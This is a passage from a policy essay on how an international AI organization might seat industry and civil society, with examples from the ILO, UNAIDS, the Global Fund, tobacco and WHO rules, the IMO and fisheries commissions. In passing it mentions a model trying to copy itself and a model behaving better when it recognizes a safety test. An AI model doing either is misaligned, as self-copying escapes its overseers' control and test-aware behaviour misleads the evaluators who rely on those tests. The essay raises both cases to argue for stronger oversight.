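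The ICJ invited six non-governmental organizations, including the main international bodies for employers and unions, to submit written statements, and several also spoke at the hearings. Some participants argued that the convention's drafting history deserved special weight because it showed what governments, employers and workers had all wanted. The judges rejected this argument and applied the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation. Voting on a convention therefore gave employers and workers no special control over how it was later interpreted.

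The opinion is not binding, as CEBRI's *The Right to Strike* notes, but governments will find it hard to dismiss because the ILO's constitution refers such disputes to the ICJ "for decision". Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) calls the opinion a turning point but probably not the end of the dispute. Employers can now argue about which strikes the convention protects. They can still challenge the experts' authority to answer that, since the ICJ never received the second question.

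The employers have only a quarter of the votes at the Conference, so their votes alone don't explain the crisis. They had so much power in 2012 because the committee needed an agreed list of cases before it could start work. An AI organization could avoid this by letting a majority choose the cases, or by automatically taking up those the experts consider most serious. Dilution through delay would be harder to avoid. Fourteen years passed between the crisis and the opinion, even longer than ClientEarth's complaint took under the Aarhus Convention. AI developers with votes could start a similar dispute over whether a duty to "secure" a model covers its attempts to copy itself.

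### Who would fill the seats

The ILO can give employers and workers votes partly because both have organizations with members. A union's members usually elect its leaders and can replace them. Even so, governments and unions have argued over who is representative since the ILO's early years. In 1922 the ICJ's predecessor advised on a dispute over the Dutch workers' delegate. The Dutch government had agreed on a candidate with three union federations that together had more members than the country's largest federation, which objected. The judges accepted the government's choice, partly because they could compare how many members the federations had.

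The ILO's system works less well where a government controls the unions. Such a government may in effect choose three or all four of its country's delegates. The Conference can refuse to admit a delegate whom a government has nominated improperly, but only by two-thirds of the votes cast. If all 748 delegates voted, 250 could block the refusal of a worker delegate whom the government had picked.

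AI developers could choose a representative, since companies already have trade associations, but someone would have to decide how many votes each company gets. If every company had one vote, thousands of small firms that build products on other companies' models would outvote the few that train the most advanced ones. If votes depended on computing power, those few would control the seat. If each country's delegation instead included one developer, the local subsidiaries of one American or Chinese firm might fill seats in dozens of delegations, because many countries have no large AI company of their own.

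"Affected communities" are even harder to represent. They include a defendant whose sentence depends on a risk score, an illustrator who has lost work to an image generator, and a patient waiting for a diagnosis. No list of these people exists, and they want different things. One patient may want a diagnostic model approved quickly because the local hospital has no specialist, while another wants it withdrawn because it missed a tumour. Their representative would have to choose between them, and neither patient could vote the representative out.

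UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on HIV and AIDS, has a practical way of filling this kind of seat. Non-governmental organizations (NGOs) choose who takes their five places on its governing body, the Programme Coordinating Board (PCB), subject to the board's formal approval. *Composition of the PCB NGO Delegation* (2022) describes how they filled one vacancy after a Bolivian delegate left for a new job and her organization had nobody to replace her. The NGO delegation advertised the place across Latin America and the Caribbean for six weeks, checked that applicants lived and worked in the region, and had a panel interview the candidates. It then nominated Fundación Huésped, represented by Gastón Devisich, for approval by the board's states.

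The selection criteria included experience of working with or representing the groups most exposed to HIV, skill in English, the backing of a strong organization and a stable internet connection. The last three make sense for a job that consists of reading documents and negotiating with diplomats, but they exclude many of the people the delegate is meant to speak for. People living with HIV did not elect the delegate. The UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation describes itself as accountable both "upward" to the board and "downward" to affected communities, but only the board has a formal vote on who joins it.

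A process like this is good enough for choosing someone to speak, because a delegate who misjudges the community's wishes can do only limited damage, but it is a weak basis for a vote on a binding rule. It would be weaker still for AI, because the people affected have less in common than people living with HIV, who share a condition and a need for treatment. An AI organization that wanted to give outsiders votes would do better to start with bodies that have members, such as unions and patients' associations, and accept that this leaves out many affected people.

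### Whether a vote is worth it

A vote gives non-state groups bargaining power that the right to speak doesn't. ILO governments that want a convention need at least 125 votes from employers and workers if everyone votes, so they have to negotiate its wording with those groups. They can ignore an observer, who has no vote. Separate votes also let delegates from the same country vote differently. For example, a delegate chosen by defence lawyers could vote against a risk-scoring program that the government had bought for its courts.

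Votes may also improve compliance. An employers' group that helped write a safety rule and voted for it will find it harder to tell its members that the rule is unworkable. The ILO's record doesn't prove this, because states choose which conventions to ratify and presumably prefer those that they and their employers find acceptable.

One objection is that developers would be voting on their own regulation. Employers at the ILO do the same, but workers there have a direct interest in opposing them and are organized to do so. No group would oppose AI developers as reliably. Developers and many of their customers may both want a model released sooner, and some of the gravest risks fall on people who have never used it. For example, a biological weapon built with a model's help would affect almost everyone, and no campaign group represents all of those people.

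The other objection is that an AI council's decisions could bind governments that voted against them. At the ILO, a government that loses a vote on a convention can decline to ratify it. If an AI council lowered a limit on training compute with immediate effect, the losing governments would have no such choice. With the ILO's proportions, a rule could bind every state even if two-thirds of the government votes went against it. States could agree to this in a treaty, but few are likely to. The ILO itself reserves budget approval to governments, which suggests that states would also want to keep binding votes for themselves.

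The ILO's system therefore suits an AI organization's drafting of new conventions that states would later ratify. It doesn't suit decisions that bind states immediately, unless a separate majority of states must also approve them.

### UNAIDS: seats without votes

UNAIDS gives non-state groups a strong position on its board but no vote. UNAIDS's *Modus Operandi of the Programme Coordinating Board* (2020) gives all the votes to 22 member states. Five NGOs and the UN agencies that sponsor the programme also participate in meetings, but the NGOs have no right to take part in formal decision-making. If the board can't reach consensus, a majority of the states present and voting decides.

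The NGOs still have two advantages over ordinary observers. The board pays their travel costs, and their delegation sits on the bureau that prepares the agenda and recommends how much time each item gets. The bureau's other members are the board's three officers, who come from member states, and the chair of the sponsoring agencies' committee. Helping to decide what governments discuss may give a group more influence than a few votes on the final decisions would.

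To save money, the UN Secretary-General proposed closing UNAIDS by the end of 2026. On 26 October the board rejected closure and chose to turn UNAIDS into a smaller "hub". allAfrica's *UN Board Rejects Plan to Phase Out UNAIDS, Opts for Reforms* (2026) describes the decision as unanimous. Cullinan (2026), in *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation*, reports that UNAIDS's staff had already fallen from 608 to 294. The NGO delegation will nominate two community representatives to the team planning the transition.

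The executive director, Winnie Byanyima, thanked civil society and activists, along with donors and the countries where UNAIDS works, for having "stood firm". The campaign may well have helped, but governments cast the votes, and some had their own reasons to keep the programme. Under the United Nations plan, the outcome still had to go to the UN's Economic and Social Council, a body of member states, which was to decide in November. That council created UNAIDS by resolution, and no founding treaty protects the programme or its NGO seats.

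### The Global Fund: votes without a treaty

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria gives non-state groups votes on its board. It is a foundation under Swiss law that pays for health programmes, mostly in poorer countries. The board has 20 voting seats, ten for donors and ten for the "implementers" that carry out the programmes. According to the Global Fund's *Constituencies*, non-state groups hold five of the 20 seats. Private companies and private foundations have one each on the donor side. NGOs from developed countries, NGOs from developing countries and affected communities have one each on the implementer side.

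The board seeks consensus first. If that failed, an earlier version of its voting rule, in the Global Fund's *Board Decisions*, required two-thirds of those present in both the donor group and the implementer group. Applied to today's seats with everyone present, that rule would require seven votes out of ten in each group. The eight government seats among the donors and the seven among the implementers could pass a motion by themselves. The five non-state members could neither pass nor block a motion without government support. But they would matter whenever governments disagreed, since a motion all five supported would need only nine of the 15 government seats.

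A powerful government can lose under such a system. In February 2026 the board set aside $260 million in "catalytic investments" for priorities beyond the ordinary country grants. *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting*, by Djoko Kamgain, cites well-placed sources who said that the United States did not support the decision. The Fund is still operating, although *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports a funding gap of $5.36 billion. In November the board approved a new way to finance malaria programmes (Global Fund, 2026).

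Governments can accept votes for charities and companies on this board because it decides how to spend voluntary donations. A government that dislikes the board's decisions can donate less, and a country can turn down a grant if it dislikes the terms. The board cannot order either one to change its laws. An AI organization could use a similar board to run a fund for computing power or training in poorer countries, where the people receiving the help would know a lot about whether it worked. If the same board could ban a model, a government that objected could not opt out by turning down a grant.

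## Companies as sources of evidence, and the risks of relying on them

AI developers can influence a binding organization without a vote, because they hold much of the evidence it needs. A developer knows how much computation went into a model, which dangerous abilities its staff tested for, and what has gone wrong since release. Outsiders can test the finished model, but they rarely see the failed tests or the training data. The developer also has money at stake, because it loses three months of sales if the council requires three more months of testing.

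### Conflict of interest and capture

A person has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to judge something fairly and a private interest that could affect their judgement. The conflict exists even if they judge honestly. For example, a scientist who owns shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest as soon as she joins a committee that assesses the company's models. Capture means that an industry steers the decisions of the body that regulates it. An organization can often spot a conflict of interest in advance, but capture is a result and may be hard to prove. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials who learn everything they know about a technology from the companies selling it may come to share those companies' view of its risks.

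How much a conflict of interest matters depends on the company's role. Suppose an AI company reports that its model gave useful answers to 12 of 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon. The company is giving evidence, which others will judge. If its chief scientist sits on the committee that discusses whether 12 is too many, the company is also advising. If the scientist joins a national delegation and drafts its voting instructions, the company is helping to decide, even though a government casts the vote.

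A company can mislead an organization by reporting only its favorable test results, even if those results are accurate. Suppose a model is so close to a test's pass mark that it has an even chance of passing on each run. A company that runs the test five times has a 97 percent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.5⁵) and can report only that one. An organization can guard against this by requiring companies to register each test before they run it and to report every result.

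### Tobacco: companies report but do not advise

Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a 2003 treaty, requires parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests", in accordance with national law. In November 2008 the parties adopted guidelines on how to do this, based on the principle that the industry's interests and public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". The guidelines also cite a finding that the industry had deliberately tried for years to subvert the work of governments and WHO.

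Under the guidelines, reprinted in WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2013), governments should deal with tobacco companies only as much as is strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public whenever possible. Nobody who works for the industry should join a government committee or advisory group on health policy, or a delegation to the treaty's conference. Governments should also refuse the industry's draft laws, voluntary codes and donations. Officials should give up any direct interests in the industry, and tell their institution if they plan to work for the industry within a set period after leaving. The guidelines also apply to state-owned tobacco companies.

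Tobacco companies may not advise or make decisions, but they still have to provide evidence. The guidelines tell governments to make companies report regularly on their production, market share, revenues, marketing and lobbying, and to penalize false or misleading reports.

Article 5.3 is binding, but the guidelines only encourage governments to follow them "to the extent possible", and they mainly cover the conduct of national governments. Governments that wanted the same protection for an AI organization's committees and secretariat would have to write it into the organization's treaty or rules of procedure.

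### The WHO framework: checks before contact

WHO needs to work with firms that make vaccines and medicines, so it can't treat every company as it treats tobacco companies. In May 2016 its member states adopted the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which sorts outside bodies into non-governmental organizations, private sector entities, philanthropic foundations and academic institutions. Before working with any such body, WHO checks who funds and runs it and assesses the risks, including conflicts of interest.

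WHO classifies a body by who controls it as well as by what it calls itself, so it treats a charity as part of the private sector if companies influence it enough. An international AI organization would need a similar rule, since AI developers fund university research and policy institutes, and OpenAI began as a non-profit.

WHO's framework rules out any engagement with the tobacco and arms industries. Other companies may supply evidence and present their views at hearings, but WHO does not accept staff on loan from them or use their money to set norms and standards. For example, a drug company can submit trial results for a new medicine but can't pay for the WHO guideline that might recommend that medicine.

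WHO can use these checks to identify whose evidence it is reading, but not to determine whether the evidence is complete. An AI developer with published accounts and no hidden owners could still leave out its worst test result.

### Shipping: company staff in national delegations

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), whose safety committee the International Court of Justice examined in 1960 when the organization had a different name, gives companies far more access than WHO does. Industry associations such as the Cruise Lines International Association can submit papers and speak at its meetings, as can environmental groups such as Friends of the Earth. Governments may also put company employees in their own delegations.

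*Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017), a report by the British think tank InfluenceMap, found that 31 percent of national delegations at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee included business representatives. Bunker Index (2018), citing figures from the campaign group Transparency International, reported that eight of the Marshall Islands' 12 representatives at the committee's July 2017 meeting worked for the private company that runs the country's ship registry. Brazil brought five advisers from Vale, a mining company with large shipping interests. Transparency International's *Weak governance at UN shipping agency delaying action on climate change* adds that such delegates can determine their government's position without being subject to conflict-of-interest rules or a code of conduct.

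The 31 percent figure shows only whether company staff were present in a delegation. It does not measure their influence, since it counts a delegation with one company adviser the same as the Marshall Islands' delegation, where company staff were the majority. *Influence and transparency at the IMO*, by Psaraftis and Kontovas, gives a more detailed count for the committee's meeting of April 2018, when it adopted its first strategy on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. Shipowners' associations or shipping companies supplied seven of Japan's 45 delegates, six of Denmark's 24 and four of Greece's ten. Eight international shipowners' associations also sent their own delegations, with 52 members according to the paper's table but 47 according to its text.

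Some companies appeared in several delegations at once. DNV GL, a classification society (a firm that inspects ships and certifies that they meet safety rules), had four people with Germany, four with Norway and two with the classification societies' own association. Psaraftis and Kontovas also found an employee of another society, Lloyd's Register, listed only under a professional association. Staff of University College London were listed under the same association, without their university's name. Any count based on the official lists will therefore miss some people.

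Kitack Lim, then IMO's Secretary-General, replied that each country alone decides who is in its delegation. In the same statement, which Marine Link's *IMO Contests ‘Corporate Capture’ Report* (2017) printed in full, he argued that hearing 77 non-governmental organizations with different viewpoints gave the results balance and credibility. His first point describes IMO's rules correctly but doesn't answer the criticism that the rules should be stricter. His second applies to observers, whose interests are usually clear from their names, and is a weaker defence of company staff who speak for a state.

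### Whether the shipping industry captured its regulator

InfluenceMap concluded that shipping associations had captured the regulatory process and stalled action on climate change. It scored companies and associations on their support for measures such as binding emission targets, using their websites, social media and statements by chief executives. Psaraftis and Kontovas objected that an association could lose points for raising a sincere concern about safety or feasibility.

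They found no evidence of a coordinated attempt to slow the talks, and put more blame on a dispute over whether developing countries should have lighter duties. But they said that proving deliberate delay would mean proving intent, which they could not do by counting delegates and submissions and drawing on their own experience at IMO. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that no such attempt took place.

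More recent events complicate the claim that industry captured IMO. In October 2025 states postponed a decision on IMO's plan to cut shipping emissions. InfluenceMap had accused the International Chamber of Shipping of leading the opposition to climate action, but according to S&P Global, the chamber's head said it was disappointed by the delay because industry needed clarity before it could invest. *Shipping Industry Closes Ranks Behind IMO Ahead of High-Stakes Climate Talks* (Schuler 2026) reports that shipping groups backed IMO again before the talks resumed. Governments caused the 2025 delay, but that doesn't settle what the industry did before 2017, since its interests may have changed.

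The closest study of how companies gain influence is Hendriksen's doctoral thesis, *Inside the Blue Box* (2020), which is based on interviews and almost 300 hours of observation at IMO between 2016 and 2018. Hendriksen found that companies succeeded mainly by making technical arguments. Government delegates saw their work as solving technical problems, so they accepted such arguments as legitimate and then judged whether they made sense. Arguments that convinced them ended up in the text if the subject wasn't too political. Companies were also helped by the fact that many governments arrived without firm positions.

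Hendriksen credits the delegates' own expertise and unwritten norms about honest argument with preventing capture. A company that made bad technical claims would lose its credibility. Hendriksen calls this a "very fragile system" because no formal rule supports it. When climate negotiators with fixed positions joined the talks on greenhouse gases, the usual way of working and the industry's influence both broke down.

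In *Breaking Through*, another thesis by an insider, Prehn (2025) disputes that companies or powerful states control the results. Prehn finds that the chair, who chooses which options to present and when to seek a decision, has the most influence on contentious subjects. But the thesis also describes a business association taking the initiative when neither IMO nor governments acted. The Danish Maritime Fund financed both theses, Hendriksen observed IMO from within Denmark's delegation, and Prehn used to work for the industry body Danish Maritime. These ties gave them access an outsider would have lacked, but are also a reason to seek confirmation from researchers without such ties. Neither researcher could observe everything companies and ministries discussed at home before the meetings.

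### Which case AI resembles

| | Tobacco guidelines | WHO framework | IMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Companies must report | Accepted after checks | Companies submit it through associations or states |
| Advice | No industry staff on committees | Companies may speak at hearings | Associations join the discussions |
| National delegations | No industry staff | Not covered | Each state decides |
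| Company money | Refused | Not for norms and standards | Private contributions accepted |

Tobacco is a poor comparison for AI as a whole. Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended, while a model that reads X-rays may save lives, and its regulator and developer both want it to work. The comparison is better for narrower questions, such as whether to ban a training run because the resulting model might be uncontrollable. A company that wants to start the run has a direct interest in preventing the ban, so giving it a seat on the committee advising on the ban would be unwise.

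A tobacco regulator can learn about the harm smoking does from hospital records, and anyone can buy a cigarette and analyse it. An AI regulator has no such independent source for an unreleased model. This makes AI more like medicines, where the manufacturer runs many of the trials, and is a good argument for WHO's approach of accepting evidence after checking where it comes from.

Shipping resembles AI in that its rules are technically detailed and some governments are close to their largest companies. But the conditions that restrained the shipping industry would be weaker in an AI organization. Shipowners, shipyards and equipment makers want different things, so one of them may expose another's weak argument, whereas the few companies that train the most advanced AI models may all oppose the same limit. Many governments also lack AI specialists who could tell a good technical argument from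 a bad one, and companies can most easily persuade governments that have no firm position.

### Would exclusion leave the regulator uninformed?

Industry groups often warn that regulators will make mistakes without them. Riviera's *MEPC in 2025* reports that when the IMO held closed talks without non-governmental organizations, Tim Wilkins, managing director of the tanker owners' association Intertanko, complained that this "ignored the vital contribution the industry makes". Wilkins represents an interested party, but several government delegates made a similar point to Hendriksen.

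The warning is a good argument against excluding companies completely, but a much weaker one for giving them seats on committees, because a treaty can compel them to hand over information. Under MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty, anyone planning a training run above the monitoring threshold would have to report the run's code, data and expected amount of computation. MIRI explains that the organization's staff could inspect the data at the company's secure site, with their access supervised and logged. They could also ask for data on the model at set points during training. Codex's experts on veterinary drugs likewise review studies that manufacturers supply.

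Compulsory reports have their own weakness, because they cover only what somebody thought to ask about. If a company's engineers have noticed that a model behaves better when it recognizes a safety test, a form for reporting test scores will not reveal this. The treaty could add a general duty to report anything that would materially change the assessment of a model, and let the expert committee question engineers at a recorded hearing. It could also protect employees who report problems their employer has left out. Both MIRI's draft and the tobacco guidelines call for protecting whistleblowers.

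Companies could still point out unworkable clauses by commenting on a published draft. This would be slower than having a company engineer in the room while the organization writes a rule, and the organization would need staff who could understand the answers it received. Those staff would be expensive, because AI companies compete for the same people.

### Company money

An organization short of money for experts may be tempted to accept it from companies. Article 9 of the WAICO Agreement allows contributions from corporations, individuals and others. The Council must approve these contributions, which may not "prejudice, restrict, distort, or alter" the organization's purposes, objectives or functions, according to Magliveras. The article also allows WAICO to earn "lawful revenue" from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean paid services to members and others.

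The second condition would be hard to apply. Suppose an AI company offers to pay for training courses in 20 countries, using its own model. Building AI skills is one of WAICO's functions, so the gift would not formally distort the organization's work. But officials in those countries would come to depend on one supplier's product, and the organization may be reluctant to criticize a donor it hopes will pay again. The Council would have to judge whether the gift was acceptable while also needing the money. Magliveras mentions no limit on the size of a contribution and no duty to publish it, though the Council could add both when it writes its financial regulations.

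Contributions from states can raise a similar worry if the money comes from an industry. IMO bases each member's share mainly on the tonnage of the ships registered under its flag. According to Psaraftis and Kontovas, Panama, which registers many foreign-owned ships, paid £20.5 million between 2014 and 2017, while the United States paid £1.0 million. Critics say this brings IMO closer to the interests of the big registries. But InfluenceMap's own later research, as Psaraftis and Kontovas describe it, found that Panama and Liberia were not particularly active in the climate talks. Paying a large share doesn't by itself show that a state controls the result.

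An AI organization could charge every developer of regulated models a compulsory fee, set by a published formula and paid into a general fund. Companies could not threaten to withdraw it, and the secretariat would have no donor to please. The fund would still shrink if regulation caused companies to train fewer large models, so members' contributions should cover the core staff. WHO's ban on private money for norms and standards is a clearer test for voluntary gifts than WAICO's ban on distortion, because an auditor can check what a gift paid for. The AI organization's ban should also cover free computing time, because the company providing it might see which tests the organization was running on its rivals.

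### Evidence that cannot be public

Some of the most useful evidence is unsuitable for an open consultation. A company's training methods are worth money to its competitors, and a full record of testing whether an AI model can help someone make biological weapons could teach readers how to make them. But a company can also call information secret because it is embarrassing, and outsiders can't check the company's reason without seeing the information.

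The International Atomic Energy Agency partly avoids the problem of sharing confidential information with outside advisers by asking them about methods. Its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, whose members are appointed by the Director General, advises him or her on the technical side of nuclear inspections. The agency does not normally publish the group's reports. Under the agency's standard inspection agreement, specific details about a country's nuclear sites may go only to the Board of Governors and to staff who need them for their work. The agency may publish summaries about nuclear material if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. Outside advisers can discuss how often to inspect a type of plant without seeing any country's confidential details. AI experts could likewise design a safety test without seeing confidential results, but they would need those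 results to advise on whether a particular model had passed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex has detailed rules for such cases. Inspectors may ask only for information they need, and staff see confidential material only if their duties require it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The organization may release general information about how the treaty is working, following rules the states have approved, but it normally needs the consent of the state concerned to release anything else. A special commission can settle disputes over alleged breaches of confidentiality. These rules give a company's secrets considerable protection, but a state's refusal to consent could also keep an awkward finding from the public.

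MIRI's draft goes further towards secrecy. Article XIII would keep the details of the organization's tests on new models secret by default. The organization could share summaries, but it could release the details only if the Director-General thought this necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from advanced AI. Secrecy is a sensible default for instructions that would help someone build a dangerous model, but the exception is too narrow for test details in general, because it would not let the Director-General publish them to correct a mistake or to show a sceptical government why a limit had to be lowered.

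Nuclear history gives mixed support to secrecy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. One stresses that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, despite its security. Another argues that secrecy can badly damage an organization's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs. Hatz also notes critics' point that private developers have a much larger role in AI than in nuclear technology. Inspectors would therefore often have to protect a company's secrets from its rivals as well as one state's secrets from another.

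### Who sees what

An organization can give different groups different levels of access to a company's evidence, rather than publishing all of it or keeping all of it secret. It might do this when, for example, a council is deciding whether to restrict a model that failed a test on biological weapons.

| Who | What they receive |
|---|---|
| A small group of cleared experts | The questions, the model's answers and access to the model |
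| All council members | The failure rate, the experts' reasoning and any dissent |
| The public | The type of danger, the overall result and the reasons for the decision |

Cleared experts, who have passed a security check and signed a secrecy agreement, can examine a company's evidence directly, so the council does not have to trust the company's account of it. But if each expert needs approval from their own government, that government can keep out a critic by calling her a security risk. The organization should therefore run the checks itself, give rejected experts reasons and allow them to appeal. It should also include experts from several countries, because a government is unlikely to accept a finding based on evidence that only a rival's scientists have seen.

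Public summaries let outsiders follow the decision, but the company should not write them or be able to veto them. The company could have a few days to point out trade secrets in the draft, and the experts would then decide what to remove. A summary could state that a model gave usable help in 12 of 1,000 attempts without printing the questions. It should also state how many tests the company ran and what kinds of evidence the experts left out, so readers know what is missing.

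The committee could divide a meeting into public and closed sessions, so that a small amount of confidential material would not close the whole meeting. It could hear the company, its critics and independent scientists in public on how the test works and what counts as failure, then review the confidential results in closed session. The company's engineers would answer questions in the closed session and leave before the experts discussed their advice. The secretariat could publish a list of attendees and their real employers, as Psaraftis and Kontovas recommend for the IMO.

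Secrecy should also have an end date. A training method may lose its commercial value within a year or two, whereas instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous. The treaty could require commercial secrets to become public after a fixed period unless the company shows that release would still do harm. It could also require the cleared experts to review security secrets at regular intervals.

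## Evidence on whether advice is followed and participation helps

Experts can see all of a company's evidence and still fail to influence the council they advise. Researchers have counted how often governments follow scientific advice, especially on fishing. Others have studied whether an organization gains trust or works better when it lets non-state groups participate. These are separate questions, because a council can welcome campaigners to its meetings and still ignore its own scientists.

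### How often fisheries commissions follow their scientists

Regional fisheries management organizations are treaty bodies in which governments set rules for fishing on the high seas and for fish that cross borders. Their scientists estimate how many fish remain and often recommend a catch limit in tonnes. The governments then set their own limit, so researchers can compare the two.

Galland, Nickson and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of clarity in scientific advice for fisheries management*, checked whether decisions followed scientific advice over the whole history of two tuna commissions. They counted a decision as following the advice only if it matched exactly.

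| | Atlantic commission, since 1970 | Western and Central Pacific commission, since 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 39.0% | 17.0% |
| Acted, but departed from the advice | 20.6% | 23.4% |
| Took no action | 40.4% | 59.6% |

When governments departed from the advice, they mostly did so by doing nothing. Inaction accounts for 66 percent of the departures in the Atlantic (40.4 out of 61.0) and 72 percent in the Pacific (59.6 out of 83.0). When the Atlantic commission did adopt a measure, it matched the advice 65 percent of the time. A default rule, under which advice takes effect unless states reject it, would therefore address the more common failure. It would not turn every case of inaction into compliance, because governments that can now block a limit by doing nothing might organize to reject it.

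The exact-match test probably understates the scientists' influence, since a commission that made most of a recommended cut counts as departing from the advice. But where the advice was vague, Galland and colleagues counted a wide range of decisions as following it, which has the opposite effect. Three of the four authors worked for the Pew Charitable Trusts, which funded the study and campaigns for stricter fishing rules.

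Vague advice also affected what governments did. In 1998 scientists recommended a limit for western Atlantic bluefin tuna of between 1,500 and 2,500 tonnes, and the commission chose 2,500. A decade later they gave an even wider range, from zero to 2,400 tonnes, but strongly advised against any increase. The commission kept the existing limit and lowered it for the following year. In 2015 governments took 2028 as the scientists' target date for the recovery of bigeye tuna, although it was only the last year in their projections. The plan the governments adopted had a 49 percent chance of meeting even that date.

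An AI committee that recommended a compute limit "between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP" could likewise expect the council to choose 10²⁴. Galland and colleagues advise scientists to avoid ranges, or to state the chance of success at each point in a range. A committee could recommend one figure and publish any dissents beside it.

Clearer wording has little effect on governments that don't want to act. The Atlantic commission disregarded advice on Mediterranean swordfish for so long that its scientists gave none in five of the years between 1996 and 2006. After a new assessment in 2016, the commission set catch limits more than 50 percent above the recommended level. By then the spawning stock was 12 percent of the size needed to support the largest sustainable catch.

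### Whether voting rules explain the difference

Fisheries commissions usually require unanimity, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the International Community Regulates Fisheries Across the Ocean* (2025), and a member can also object to a measure and be exempt from it. These rules may help explain the poor record, but Galland and colleagues did not test the effect of voting rules, and two commissions that differ in age, members and fish are too few to isolate it.

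European Union fisheries ministers can set catch limits by a qualified majority, so no single country has a veto. They still consistently set limits above scientific advice, according to *Uncovering the EU member states most responsible for setting fishing quotas*, a briefing by Carpenter for the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank that wants lower quotas. Majority voting helps scientists when most governments agree with them and a few would otherwise block their advice, but it makes them easier to overrule when most governments want to catch more fish.

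The record on hazardous chemicals fits the first of these situations better. Under the Rotterdam Convention's consensus rule, the 2017 conference listed four chemicals and deferred decisions on four others, according to SPREP, the environment programme of the Pacific islands. In 2025 the conference listed two of ten. The drop looks steep partly because uncontroversial chemicals leave the agenda once governments list them, while blocked ones come back and count as failures again. A Kenyan campaigner quoted in Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos as countries resist transparency* says the herbicide paraquat has been blocked at six conferences.

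In 2019 the parties at the Rotterdam conference broke a deadlock after 15 years of negotiations by voting to adopt a procedure for dealing with states that break the rules. Under the Stockholm Convention's three-quarters rule, states have never overturned the expert committee's recommendations, though they have added many exemptions. Voting rules therefore probably explain a good part of the difference between the two chemicals treaties. They explain less about fisheries, where many of the governments taking part represent fishing fleets.

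Following advice is useful only if it leads to better results, and this is also hard to measure. In a study dated 24 November 2025, a team including researchers from Georgetown University scored 16 fisheries organizations on 100 indicators, such as catch limits and rules on accidental catches (Mongabay, *Study finds more laggards than leaders among high seas fisheries managers*, 2025). The scores ranged from 29.5 to 61.5 out of 100 and averaged 46, according to the Global Seafood Alliance, an industry association. On average, 56 percent of the fish stocks these organizations manage were overexploited or had fallen too low to recover naturally.

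Organizations with better scores did not have healthier stocks. Good management may still help, because governments often tighten the rules only after a stock has collapsed. Global Seafood Alliance's *A synthetic control approach to estimate the effect of total allowable catch* makes this point about catch limits. Governments typically apply them to depleted stocks, so simply comparing stocks with and without limits would make the limits look harmful.

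### Which organizations let outsiders in

The largest body of data on access for non-state groups comes from Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations*. They sorted a list of 182 organizations by subject and region, so that lesser-known ones would be included, and drew a random sample of 50. They recorded the formal rules on access to 298 of these organizations' councils, committees, secretariats and other bodies from 1950 to 2010. Non-state groups included companies, charities and research bodies.

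They scored each arrangement as follows:

(depth + range) × permanence × codification

Depth, from 0 to 4, measures what outsiders may do, and range, also from 0 to 4, measures how many of them qualify. Permanence is 1 for a lasting right and 0.5 for access by invitation. Codification is 1.5 if the right is in a treaty, 1 if it is in a resolution or similar rule, and 0.5 if officials granted it. Each arrangement's score is (depth + range) × permanence × codification. At the UN's Economic and Social Council, a resolution gives recognized NGOs a lasting right to make statements, which scores (3 + 2) × 1 × 1 = 5. An NGO programme held alongside the Asian Development Bank's annual meetings scores (2 + 2) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. A body's overall score is the average of its arrangements' scores.

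Access grew slowly until 1990 and quickly afterwards. By 2010, 208 of the bodies were at least partly open and 86 were entirely closed. Nearly three-quarters of the increase came from existing bodies that changed their rules. Bodies that monitor and enforce members' obligations were the most open, and decision-making bodies were the least open. By subject, human rights bodies were the most open, while finance and security bodies were the most closed.

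Tallberg and colleagues then tested which characteristics predicted access. The strongest positive predictor was how democratic an organization's member states were. Access was also greater where members had strong incentives to break the rules, which makes outside watchdogs useful. Technical complexity made no significant difference, possibly because organizations set up their own scientific committees when they need expertise. An AI organization would need help detecting violations, which favors access, but it would also deal with security, which works against it.

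These data cover formal rights but not informal contacts, and they do not measure who used the access or whether it improved anything. *The stakeholder model paradox* uses data on more than 8,000 organizations to examine who uses access. It finds that as politics becomes more global, more of the groups active at international organizations defend domestic interests. Greater access partly offsets this and attracts more global civic groups than global business groups.

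### Whether participation wins trust

Agné, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2015) surveyed non-state organizations with varying degrees of involvement in international bodies and found that involvement did not lead them to see those bodies as more democratically legitimate (*Does stakeholder involvement foster democratic legitimacy in international organizations?*). Supporters of participation often argue that it makes an organization more legitimate, meaning that people accept its right to exercise authority. The survey tested this argument on the groups that should be easiest to convince.

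This seriously weakens the claim that participation builds trust by itself. It does not show that participation is worthless, because groups that attend many meetings also have more chances to see governments ignore them. The civil society coalitions that attended the Global Dialogue in Geneva made a similar complaint.

The general public may react differently. In *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, Bernauer and Gampfer (2013) ran three survey experiments about climate negotiations. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay (Gampfer 2013, *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?*).

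In the first experiment, participants filled five places in their country's delegation, and most chose a fairly even mix of officials and civil society representatives. In the second, some participants saw a delegation made up only of officials, while others saw one that also included an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. Participants rated the two delegations almost equally on transparency, representation and the ability to reach a good agreement, although they somewhat distrusted the business representatives.

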